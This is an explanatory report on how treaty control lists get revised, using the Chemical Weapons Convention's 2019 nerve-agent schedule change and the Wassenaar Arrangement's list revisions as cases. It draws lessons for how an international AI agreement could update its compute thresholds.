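# Who updates the definitions in arms control agreements, and how an AI agreement could revise its thresholds

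## Why agreements keep their definitions in lists that can be changed

In arms control agreements, states promise to give up certain weapons, to limit them or to let others inspect them. Members of related agreements on export control promise to license, and sometimes to refuse, sales of goods and technology that could help a buyer build such weapons. In both kinds of agreement, the description of what the promise covers goes out of date faster than the promise itself. A promise never to make chemical weapons can stand for decades, but a list of the chemicals it covers starts to go out of date as soon as a chemist makes a new one.

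Changing a treaty is slow because governments must negotiate and sign the new text, and then each must ratify it (formally accept it as binding), often after a vote in parliament. Negotiators therefore tend to put the promise in the main text and the detail in a control list, an annex or separate document that names the chemicals, equipment, software or computing capacity the rules cover. The list can be changed through an easier procedure.

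Drafters usually limit what may go into such an annex. Under *Article 10* of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, as published by UNEP, annexes are as binding as the articles but may contain only "scientific, technical and administrative matters". The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases similarly limits any annex its parties add later. Its Annex B lists each industrialised country's emissions target. These targets are the countries' actual commitments, even though they appear in a table of numbers, so the parties can change Annex B only through the full amendment procedure and with the written consent of the country concerned. The United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties reproduces this rule.

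### Formal amendment

The default rules for amending treaties come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 39 lets the parties to a treaty amend it by agreement. Under Article 40, when a treaty has many parties, all of them must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating and deciding on it. The amendment binds only the states that join it. The old treaty still applies to states that stay out, including in their dealings with states that have joined the amendment. A formal amendment is a change that binds states only through this full procedure, usually with ratification by each of them.

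Article 41 also lets two or more parties change a treaty among themselves, provided that they do not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Lawyers call this modification. A commentary on *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties* calls the distinction between amendment and modification clear-cut in theory but difficult to handle in practice.

The United Nations handbook lists the risk of different rules for different parties as a drawback of formal amendment. This is a serious problem in arms control, since a state that accepts a tighter limit wants its rivals under the same limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (adopted in 1996 and not yet in force) avoid it by making amendments binding on all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away. But a conference must first adopt the amendment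 by a majority of all parties, with no state voting against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. A single state can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, and any supporter can delay it by ratifying late.

Article 40 opens with "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", so a treaty may contain its own quicker procedure for changing its lists, numbers and definitions. A change that states make through this procedure, without ratifying it, is a technical change. States still consent to such changes, but they do so in advance, when they ratify the treaty that contains the procedure.

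### Four rules for deciding a technical change

In a hypothetical agreement, thirty states license exports of underwater drones that can dive deeper than 500 metres. Shallower drones improve, and one member proposes changing the threshold to 300 metres. Whether the change passes depends on the agreement's decision rule.

Under consensus, a proposal fails if any member formally objects, but members that dislike it can let it pass by staying silent. If 29 of 30 members support moving the line from 500 metres to 300 metres and one objects, it stays at 500 metres for all members.

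A no-objection period is a fixed time after which a change counts as approved unless a state objects. The secretariat circulates the 300-metre proposal on 1 March and allows ninety days for objections. No state objects by 30 May, so the new line applies to all thirty states.

Under a binding majority vote, the losing side must follow the result. If an agreement requires a two-thirds majority and its members vote 21 to 9 for a threshold of 300 metres, the new threshold applies to all thirty, and the nine who voted against it can comply or leave.

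Under a majority vote with opt-out, each state may declare that an adopted change does not bind it. The vote is again twenty-one to nine, and two of the nine opt out before the deadline. The line is now 300 metres for twenty-eight members and 500 metres for the other two.

Consensus and the no-objection period both let a single state block a change. With a no-objection period, however, a government that has no view on underwater drones, or no expert to form one, consents by doing nothing. Treaties vary in how long the period lasts and how many objections it takes to block a change. Under a 1958 agreement on motor vehicle parts, an amendment to a technical regulation passes after three months without objection and takes effect two months later. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances allows eighteen months and uses the method to amend the convention itself. Under the 1999 convention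 against the financing of terrorism, an addition to the annex fails only if a third of the parties object within 180 days, although states must still ratify it afterwards.

Amendments that a majority can impose on all parties are rarer and more politically sensitive. The best-known case is the Charter of the United Nations. An amendment to the Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it, so the majority can bind any state except those five without its consent. The United Nations handbook recommends binding amendments for the constitutions of treaty bodies, where uniform rules matter most, and warns that some states may have trouble with them under domestic law.

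Opt-outs spare governments that trouble, and drafters often combine them with the other rules. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the parties first try for consensus on a change to an ordinary annex. If that fails, they can adopt it by three quarters of those present and voting, and it takes effect after six months for every party that has not sent a notice of non-acceptance. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants gives a party a year to reject a new annex in this way. The Council of Europe has also used a procedure of this kind for technical appendices to its treaties. Like formal amendments, opt-outs can leave two sets of rules under one treaty. That may be tolerable for a pollutant, but with a weapon, the states that opt out may be the ones the others most wanted to bind.

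### Five questions for any procedure

The decision rule is only one part of a procedure. Comparing agreements means asking who may propose a change, who decides, what a dissenting state can do, how long a change takes, and whether states have ever used the power. For the first two questions, it helps to distinguish technical bodies from deciding bodies. A technical body consists of experts or secretariat staff who evaluate, draft or propose changes. A deciding body, usually made up of states, is the one whose decision makes a change take effect. The same people sometimes fill both roles.

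Under the nuclear test ban treaty, any party can propose a change to certain parts of the protocol and annexes, as long as the change concerns only "matters of an administrative or technical nature". The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, has 60 days to evaluate the consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within a further 90 days, the change passes, and it normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If each period runs its full length, the process takes about a year.

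A dissenting state cannot opt out of a change. It can object, which sends the proposal to the conference of all parties. The conference then also decides whether the matter was technical. An objection therefore causes delay and forces an open debate, whereas under the vehicle-parts agreement it ends the matter. Nobody has used the procedure because the treaty is not in force, but the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a nearly identical one in 2019 to add nerve agents to their lists.

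### What an AI agreement would have to define

An agreement on AI needs a test for which models its rules cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals published since 2023, found that most base this test on the amount of computation used to make a model.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer processes a large amount of data and adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*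 (2024), an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run at one of the EU AI Act's thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP, would take a thousand such chips about a year.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

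The rule for what counts towards a compute threshold can also go out of date. Developers improve a model after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning it on selected data. The EU AI Act's recitals count the compute used for this towards the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because in 2024 it usually came to around one per cent of the main run. That share could change if developers change how they work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that developers can now also raise a model's abilities by letting it run for longer on each problem, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

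The obvious alternative is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability, such as success on a defined test, above which a rule applies. It is closer to what governments worry about, since a model does harm through what it can do, but ability is hard to measure. Small changes in how testers word a question can greatly change the result, and failing to find an ability does not prove that it is absent. Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the primary trigger because they cannot cover every risk that an advanced system might pose. Compute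 is more practical in that a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. Heim and Koessler therefore treat it as a first filter and use capability tests to decide what should happen to the models it catches.

A compute threshold becomes less effective over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let a later model reach the same ability with less training compute. Suppose that a model able to help design a dangerous virus takes 10 units of compute to train, and an agreement bans training runs above 8. If researchers then find a method that needs only 5 units, developers can train the dangerous model without breaking the agreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a second way to measure this progress, which is to hold the compute budget fixed and track how much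 more capable models become each year. Models trained just below a fixed threshold therefore grow more capable over time, as do those just above it. Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute will not by itself stop AI from advancing, even if the cap is below the amounts that developers commonly use.

For Barnett, this means the threshold must come down whenever a catastrophically dangerous model can be trained below it. There are also reasons to raise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes better chips, which provide more FLOP per dollar, from better algorithms, which get more performance from each FLOP. Cheaper chips don't make a model at the threshold more capable, but they let more and smaller developers cross it, which makes oversight more expensive. Heim and Koessler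 add that governments may learn that models above the threshold are harmless, or that societies have become better at coping with them. Someone therefore has to weigh these considerations at each revision, even if a formula lowers the threshold automatically.

Experts disagree about how often thresholds should be reviewed. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call for a review at least every year, while Heim and Koessler call for one at least every couple of months. Even the test ban's quick procedure, which takes about a year, is slow by the second standard.

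*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests borrowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's split between formal amendments and technical changes. That looks like a natural way to let an AI agreement revise its thresholds, but it is less certain that governments would accept a compute threshold as a technical matter. Like the Kyoto targets, a compute threshold limits what a country's industry may do, and the Kyoto parties excluded their targets from the easier procedure.

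*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI chips, is more sceptical still. Its thresholds set how large a group of chips may be without such checks, and it expects that member states would have to renegotiate them continuously, because nothing could stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring a new limit. The enforcement problem is real, but it applies equally to a limit that every parliament has ratified. A shorter procedure would still spare willing states a round of ratification each time the threshold changes.

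## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2019 change to its schedules

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons and to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply. All member states sit in its Conference, which normally meets once a year. The Conference elects 41 of them to an Executive Council for two-year terms, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work.

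In November 2019 the Conference added toxic chemicals to the Convention's lists for the first time. The change followed a poisoning in England with an unlisted nerve agent, a poison that stops nerves from controlling muscles. Two states objected during the process, so the case shows how the procedure works when governments are on bad terms.

### A ban that does not depend on a list

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) as a chemical weapon, unless the holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The allowed purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

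A water company, for example, may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone fills a bomb with it, even though chlorine is on none of the Convention's lists. OPCW investigators reported that chlorine was used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, but the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) described states as still divided over that finding. Quantity also matters. A defence laboratory may hold a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but testing masks would not explain several tonnes.

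The criterion does not go out of date, because it covers chemicals that nobody has yet made. But it is hard to use as a basis for inspections, because a great many factories and laboratories hold something toxic. The Convention therefore has an Annex on Chemicals with three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals known from past weapons programmes and the ingredients for the last step of making them. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial use. A chemical's schedule determines what a state must declare about it and how often inspectors may visit.

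A schedule can also limit what states may do with a chemical, and Schedule 1 has the strictest limits. But a note at the head of the lists, reprinted in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A government that makes a new nerve agent as a weapon therefore breaks the Convention whether or not the agent is on a schedule, and must declare and destroy what it has made. Britain relied on this in March 2018, when it accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s, even though the agent in question was on no schedule.

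An unlisted agent is mainly exempt from routine oversight. A laboratory that studies it for an allowed purpose doesn't have to report the work, accept regular inspections of it or give notice before sending a sample abroad. Adding the agent to Schedule 1 imposes these requirements and also bans some things that were legal before. A state may then use the agent only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may not transfer any to a state outside the Convention. The ban on chemical weapons does not change, which may be one reason governments agreed in advance that others could change the schedules over their objection.

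### Article XV, step by step

Under Article XV, paragraph 4 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, all changes to the Annex on Chemicals follow a short procedure that does not require ratification. Changes to the other annexes can follow it only if they are administrative or technical. The negotiators thus settled that the chemical lists are a technical matter, so states do not have to reopen that question with each new chemical. A few provisions can be changed only by formal amendment, which a single negative vote defeats. These are mainly the rules on challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of a site in another.

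Paragraph 5 sets out the procedure, which follows nearly the same steps as the test ban treaty's. Any member state may propose a change, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. The Council's 90 days start when it receives the proposal, so if the Director-General takes the full 60, the Council has about a month to consider the evaluation.

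A recommendation to adopt needs the support of two thirds of all Council members, or 28 of 41. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, regional groups fill the Council, and 16 of the seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. The countries that a badly drawn list would hurt most are therefore well represented on the Council.

Once the Council has notified all states of its recommendation to adopt or reject a proposal, they have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands. An objection can therefore delay a proposal the Council supports or save one it opposes.

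A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, which must treat it as a matter of substance. This means the Conference first seeks consensus. If it finds none, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to bring the sides together during that time. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the proposal. If all 154 states that attended in 2019 had voted, a change would have needed 103 votes, so 52 states could have blocked it.

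An objecting state can therefore delay a change, but it can block the change only if more than a third of the voters oppose it. (In the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of some forty states, a single member can block a change.) An objecting state also can't opt out of an approved change, which takes effect for every party, normally 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

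An objection can add most of a year to the procedure, because the Conference normally meets annually. Supporters of an urgent change could probably shorten the wait by seeking a special session, because Article XV refers to the Conference's "next session" without specifying a regular one. The Council can request a special session, as can any member with the support of a third of the membership, and the session must open within 30 days of the request.

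A Scientific Advisory Board provides scientific advice. The Director-General appoints its members for their expertise, after consulting the member states, and they serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments. The Board may recommend changes to the schedules, and the Director-General may evaluate changes that states have proposed. Only states can formally propose a change or decide whether to adopt it, either by vote or by raising no objection.

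### From a poisoning to two proposals

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Nine days later Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its materials. Russia rejected the accusation. At Britain's request an OPCW team collected its own samples, and several independent laboratories identified the chemical Britain had reported. On 30 June a second exposure to the chemical, in nearby Amesbury, led to the death of Dawn Sturgess.

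Governments and journalists called the poison a novichok, after a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied. The OPCW avoids the word in its documents. The fullest account of what followed is *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, for the United Nations disarmament research institute.

At Council meetings in April 2018, Guatemala asked whether the case called for the Article XV procedure, and Italy wanted the Secretariat and the Scientific Advisory Board to help decide what measures to propose. Russia, itself accused, suggested that the Director-General draft a decision on changing the schedules. As Kelle points out, these governments had overlooked that the procedure requires a formal proposal from a state. The Director-General did ask the Board for a report on new types of nerve agent,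 and in early July the Board recommended considering whether to change the schedules.

On 16 October 2018, more than seven months after the poisoning, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally and jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. An entry for a family covers many related chemicals, so a small variation on a known agent does not automatically fall outside the list. Article XV sets no deadline for proposing a change, because no state is obliged to propose one.

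Russia submitted its own package of five families on 30 November, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2019), though the Conference's decision on the package gives 29 November. Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent.

| Step | Time allowed | Joint proposal | Russian package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | No limit | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
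| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, adopt | 25 February 2019, reject |
| Objection | 90 days | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019, as modified |
| Announcement to all states | No fixed limit | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
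| Entry into force | 180 days | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The bodies met every deadline. The Director-General delivered the first evaluation on day 59 of the 60 allowed, and the Council made its recommendation on the last of its 90 days.

On 14 January the Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. On 25 February a draft decision to recommend the Russian package failed in a vote. The Secretariat had concluded that one of the package's five families did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Many delegations would have accepted the other four, but Russia had submitted the five together.

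The Council never voted to recommend rejection. According to the OPCW's record of the Conference, states considered the package to be recommended for rejection because the Council had not recommended adoption. Under this reading, fourteen Council members can get a proposal rejected by not voting for it, unless any state uses the no-objection period to insist that the full Conference consider the proposal.

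Burundi used that right on 9 April 2019 to object to the rejection of the Russian package. Russia objected to the joint proposal the same day, five days before it would have passed. As a result, both proposals went to the Conference together in November.

Over the summer the four proposing states consulted with the Secretariat's help. They could not agree on a single merged text, but on 24 September Russia submitted a modified version of its package that took account of the criticism. The United States and Britain responded favourably in public. When the Conference opened on 25 November, many delegations supported adopting both proposals and none openly opposed it. Two days later the Conference adopted both together by consensus.

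Governments were less cooperative on other matters that week. The next day the Conference voted on the OPCW's budget, which included money for identifying who had used chemical weapons. The budget passed by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran voted against it. A majority had created that investigative power in June 2018, also by a vote. So delegates knew that the two-thirds rule could be used and that a lone objector would probably lose. The possibility of a vote on the schedules may have helped to produce the consensus, although the Russian concessions and the overlap between the two lists would also explain it.

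Without the objections, the joint proposal would have passed on 14 April 2019 and could have taken effect that October, nearly eight months earlier than it did. But the Russian package would have failed, at least until Russia proposed it again. Schedule 1 eventually gained four new entries. Two are the chemical families from the joint proposal, which also cover some of the chemicals on the Russian list, and the other two came only from the Russian proposal.

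The Conference also found, in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), that the joint proposal met the requirements of paragraph 4 and the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the same two findings for the Russian proposal. The problem with the fifth Russian family had concerned those guidelines. Because the Secretariat could assess a proposal against them, Russia had a specific defect it could fix.

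### Entry into force, and the Canadian exception

The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General announced its approval on 10 December 2019, according to the OPCW's notice. Kelle gives the date as 20 June 2020, which is an error. The process took 600 days from the joint proposal to entry into force.

The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives a third date, recording the change as in force for Canada on 5 February 2021. Under Article XV, however, a change takes effect for all parties on the same day, and Global Affairs Canada's *Chemical weapons* also gives the June 2020 date. The treaty collection doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Canada's obligations to other states began in June 2020 and that February 2021 marks the end of some step in its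 own procedure for accepting treaty changes.

Canadian law took even longer to catch up. Parliament had copied the original chemical lists into the act that carries out the Convention in Canada, and the copy would be out of date as soon as the new entries took effect. Global Affairs Canada's *Government of Canada amends Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020) announced a bill on 10 March 2020 to delete the copy and refer readers to the OPCW's list instead. That bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, as openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* shows. A second bill passed the Senate in December 2020 but did not become law either. The third, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2024), received assent on 20 June 2024 and deleted the copy.

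Canada took more than four years to remove the list from its statute, over twice as long as it took to change the list internationally. Any technical change can face this delay. States can agree in advance to be bound by a new list, but if their laws contain a copy of the old one, those laws stay out of date until a legislature acts. Canada's solution was to refer to the OPCW's current list. The same approach would work for a number such as a compute threshold, but a parliament would have to accept that an international body can change what its law refers to.

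### What the new entries required

Since 7 June 2020, the new chemicals have been subject to the Schedule 1 rules, which the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out. States may work with Schedule 1 chemicals only at a few kinds of declared facility. Each state may have one small production site and one site for research into protection, along with laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must declare a new facility at least 180 days before work begins, report every year on its activities in the past year and its plans for the next, and give notice of transfers to other states.

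The treaty has rules for facilities that existed when a state joined and for those built later, but none for a laboratory already working legally with a chemical when the Conference adds it to Schedule 1. The Secretariat filled this gap itself. Since states had to report their plans for 2021 by 2 October 2020, it concluded that they must declare such laboratories by the same date. For sites that states had already declared, it could have required work on the newly added chemicals to stop for 180 days after a state reported changes to the site, but it decided that prompt notice was enough and the work could continue.

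These decisions were sensible, and a technical body made them without a vote. Changing a list also requires many smaller rules, such as deadlines, how to treat existing activity and what counts as a late report, and states tend to leave these to the staff. These decisions also meant that the first routine reports on the new chemicals came due about two and a half years after the poisoning.

Listing the new chemicals also helped the laboratories. The Council has since approved reference data on some of these chemicals for the database the OPCW uses to analyse samples, as the Scientific Advisory Board had recommended. Kelle infers from these additions that some member states do have relevant facilities, though it is unclear how many.

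### Why the list came late

The schedules went unchanged for 23 years, although people had been writing publicly about novichoks since at least 1995. The procedure allowed any state to propose adding them at any time, but none formally did so until October 2018.

Part of the reason was a lack of reliable information. Publications described the agents differently, and when the Board looked into the subject in 2011, in preparation for a review conference two years later, it found nothing that could scientifically confirm any of the descriptions. Little more reliable information was available when the Director-General asked again in 2018, but by then OPCW teams had collected samples from a real attack.

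Secret chemical weapons are inherently hard to add to a list because states need a description that other governments can check. The government that developed the chemical knows the most about it but has the least reason to provide a description. Other governments may have learned something through their intelligence services and prefer to keep it quiet. In the 2019 case, the proof that made an entry possible came from victims.

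The updated list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and analysis of his samples revealed a nerve agent that resembled several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule, even though the new entries included whole families of chemicals.

Poisoning a person with an unlisted agent violates the Convention under the general-purpose criterion, so the gap in the schedule did not make it legal. Listing the agent would not have exposed a secret programme either, because a government hiding a weapon would leave it out of its annual report. Kelle treats the 2019 change as a technical fix and asks whether it solved the Convention's deeper compliance problems or only masked them for a time. He recommends that member states reaffirm and clarify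 the general-purpose criterion, arguing that any list will implement a general ban imperfectly.

The criticism is fair, but the Convention's broader ban still applies to chemicals missing from the schedules. An AI agreement that restricted only training runs above a compute threshold would have no such ban, so each month of delay in changing the threshold would matter more.

### The 2021 decision: a new reading instead of a new entry

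Two years after the nerve agent decisions, the Conference dealt with another disputed group of chemicals without changing the schedules. These chemicals, such as anaesthetics and strong painkillers, act on the central nervous system. As an aerosol they can make a roomful of people unconscious, and they can also kill, because nobody controls how much each person inhales. The Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so a government could claim that its police were entitled to use them this way. Delegations had already raised the subject at the 2019 session, according to the CWC Coalition.

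In late 2021, the Conference voted to adopt an understanding that aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. The decision narrowed the law enforcement exception in the general-purpose criterion without adding any chemicals to the schedules.

Adding these chemicals to the schedules would have been a poor solution, because the schedules sort chemicals by substance and states objected to a particular use. Hospitals need many of these substances every day, and Schedule 1 restrictions would have burdened doctors and drug companies without resolving governments' disagreement over how police may use them.

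The route was also shorter. Under Article VIII, the Conference may decide any matter within the Convention's scope, with the same rule of consensus first and a two-thirds majority if that fails. Such a decision needs no evaluation by the Director-General, no 90-day period for objections and no 180-day wait before it takes effect.

The understanding's legal force is less certain, however. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means counts in interpreting it. A state that voted against the understanding can argue that a majority vote is not an agreement between the parties, and that it never accepted this reading of its obligations. It cannot argue this when the Conference changes a schedule, because on joining the Convention it accepted that changes under Article XV take effect for all parties.

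## The Wassenaar Arrangement's annual list revision and the Russian veto

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). They revise their common control lists every year by consensus, so a single member can block a change, whereas two thirds of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members can outvote an objector. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Arrangement, so since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 the yearly revision has required two states at war with each other to agree on the same text.

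### A successor to COCOM, without a treaty

The Arrangement, named after a Dutch town, replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist states from 1950 until March 1994. COCOM had 17 members, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. They agreed on the successor in December 1995, and the new group adopted its founding document, the Initial Elements, in July 1996.

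In *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, former American export control official William Reinsch describes what changed when the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM. COCOM was aimed at the Soviet Union and its satellites, and its members could veto each other's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no named target, and each government decides for itself which sales to license. It also admitted former adversaries, including Russia, though China is not a member.

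The Arrangement is voluntary, so its members' commitments are political rather than legal. They promise to control exports of everything on two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods and technologies. No parliament has to ratify a change to either list, and no body can punish a member that ignores a change. The lists become law in a country only when its government writes them into its export rules.

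### The yearly cycle

Member governments propose changes, and an Experts Group reviews the proposals during the year. The Group is a technical body, but its members represent their governments, unlike the OPCW's scientific advisers, so a proposal that one government opposes can fail at this stage. The Group sends its recommendations to the Plenary, the decision-making body of all 42 member states. The Plenary normally meets once a year in Vienna, usually in December.

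Every change to the lists requires consensus, including the removal of an item. Without agreement the old text stays, which favours members who prefer the current list. In 2020 the pandemic forced the members to cancel all their meetings, and the 2019 lists remained in force. Revision is slow even in normal years. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that adding a technology can take up to three years.

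The Arrangement publishes new lists quickly. The 2025 Plenary ended on 4 December, and the lists appeared the next day, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Members take longer to update their national laws, and they have no common deadline. The European Union put the 2025 changes into effect on 20 November 2026, 351 days after the Plenary closed. In the meantime, an exporter in one member state may need a licence for something that a competitor in another can export without one.

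A state that dislikes a change can block it, or agree to it in Vienna and then delay it at home without breaking any legal obligation. The United States agreed to a control on hacking tools and then delayed it in this way.

### A definition of "intrusion software"

By the early 2010s several companies were selling governments software for breaking into phones and computers, and some of the buyers used it against journalists and dissidents. Britain proposed a control, and the December 2013 Plenary adopted it along with one on equipment for monitoring internet traffic. (The same Plenary loosened the performance ceilings for digital computers, which have a longer history.)

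The experts defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal path by which a program runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

The control covered systems and programs specially designed to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (in export control, the know-how) for developing it. It did not cover the intrusion software itself, so on paper it applied to spyware vendors and not to their victims. Otherwise, a person travelling abroad with an infected phone could have counted as an arms exporter.

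Security researchers objected that the definition did not distinguish them from the vendor. To show that a flaw in a program is real, a researcher usually writes an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. This matches the second branch of the definition almost word for word, so a written explanation of how the exploit works could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies hired to test customers' defences by attacking them had the same problem, since their tools generate and deliver exploits.

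The lists exempt know-how in the public domain. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) repeats this rule at the head of the EU's own list. A researcher could therefore publish a security flaw for anyone to read, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to warn a foreign manufacturer privately.

The EU added the 2013 text to its list at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule on 20 May 2015, and software companies and independent researchers protested that it would slow the repair of software flaws. According to NTI, the US government accepted on 4 March 2016 that the members had to renegotiate the control. The Plenary that December did not settle the matter.

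The December 2017 Plenary kept the definition of intrusion software but narrowed the controls that rested on it. The control on know-how no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it) or cyber incident response (exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack). The members also replaced "operation" with the narrower term "command and control" to describe the systems from which an attacker directs software already planted on a target. The United States published its own rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after agreeing to the control.

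The first attempt failed because attackers and defenders use the same methods, so even the experts' accurate description of the technology could not tell them apart. The 2017 text works better because it depends on who receives the information and for what purpose, which is close to how the Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine. Officials can apply such a test, although they have to judge each exporter's purpose. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* lists both spyware and AI systems among the things that current export control regimes are poorly equipped to govern. A capability threshold for AI models that can find software flaws would have the same problem, since defenders want that ability too.

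The correction took four years, although the members were still cooperating and the United States wanted the change. An ordinary drafting mistake can therefore last for years under a yearly consensus procedure, even when no member is using its veto for political ends.

### What consensus has meant since 2022

The Arrangement does not publish who blocked which proposal, so outsiders learn about Russian vetoes from other governments and from researchers, whose accounts agree. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto. The European Commission said in the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) that the export control groups had made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour following its war against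 Ukraine.

Reinsch wrote in 2023 that Russia's membership had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible". SWP, a German foreign policy institute, described the Arrangement as frozen. But in 2024 the members adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal alloy powders used in advanced 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). They also clarified entries on directed energy weapons and on materials for making semiconductors.

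The 2025 Plenary did less. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls. It mentions updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of underwater vision systems and certain temperature sensors that no longer have military significance. The Chair scheduled the next Plenary, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary meeting, for December 2026.

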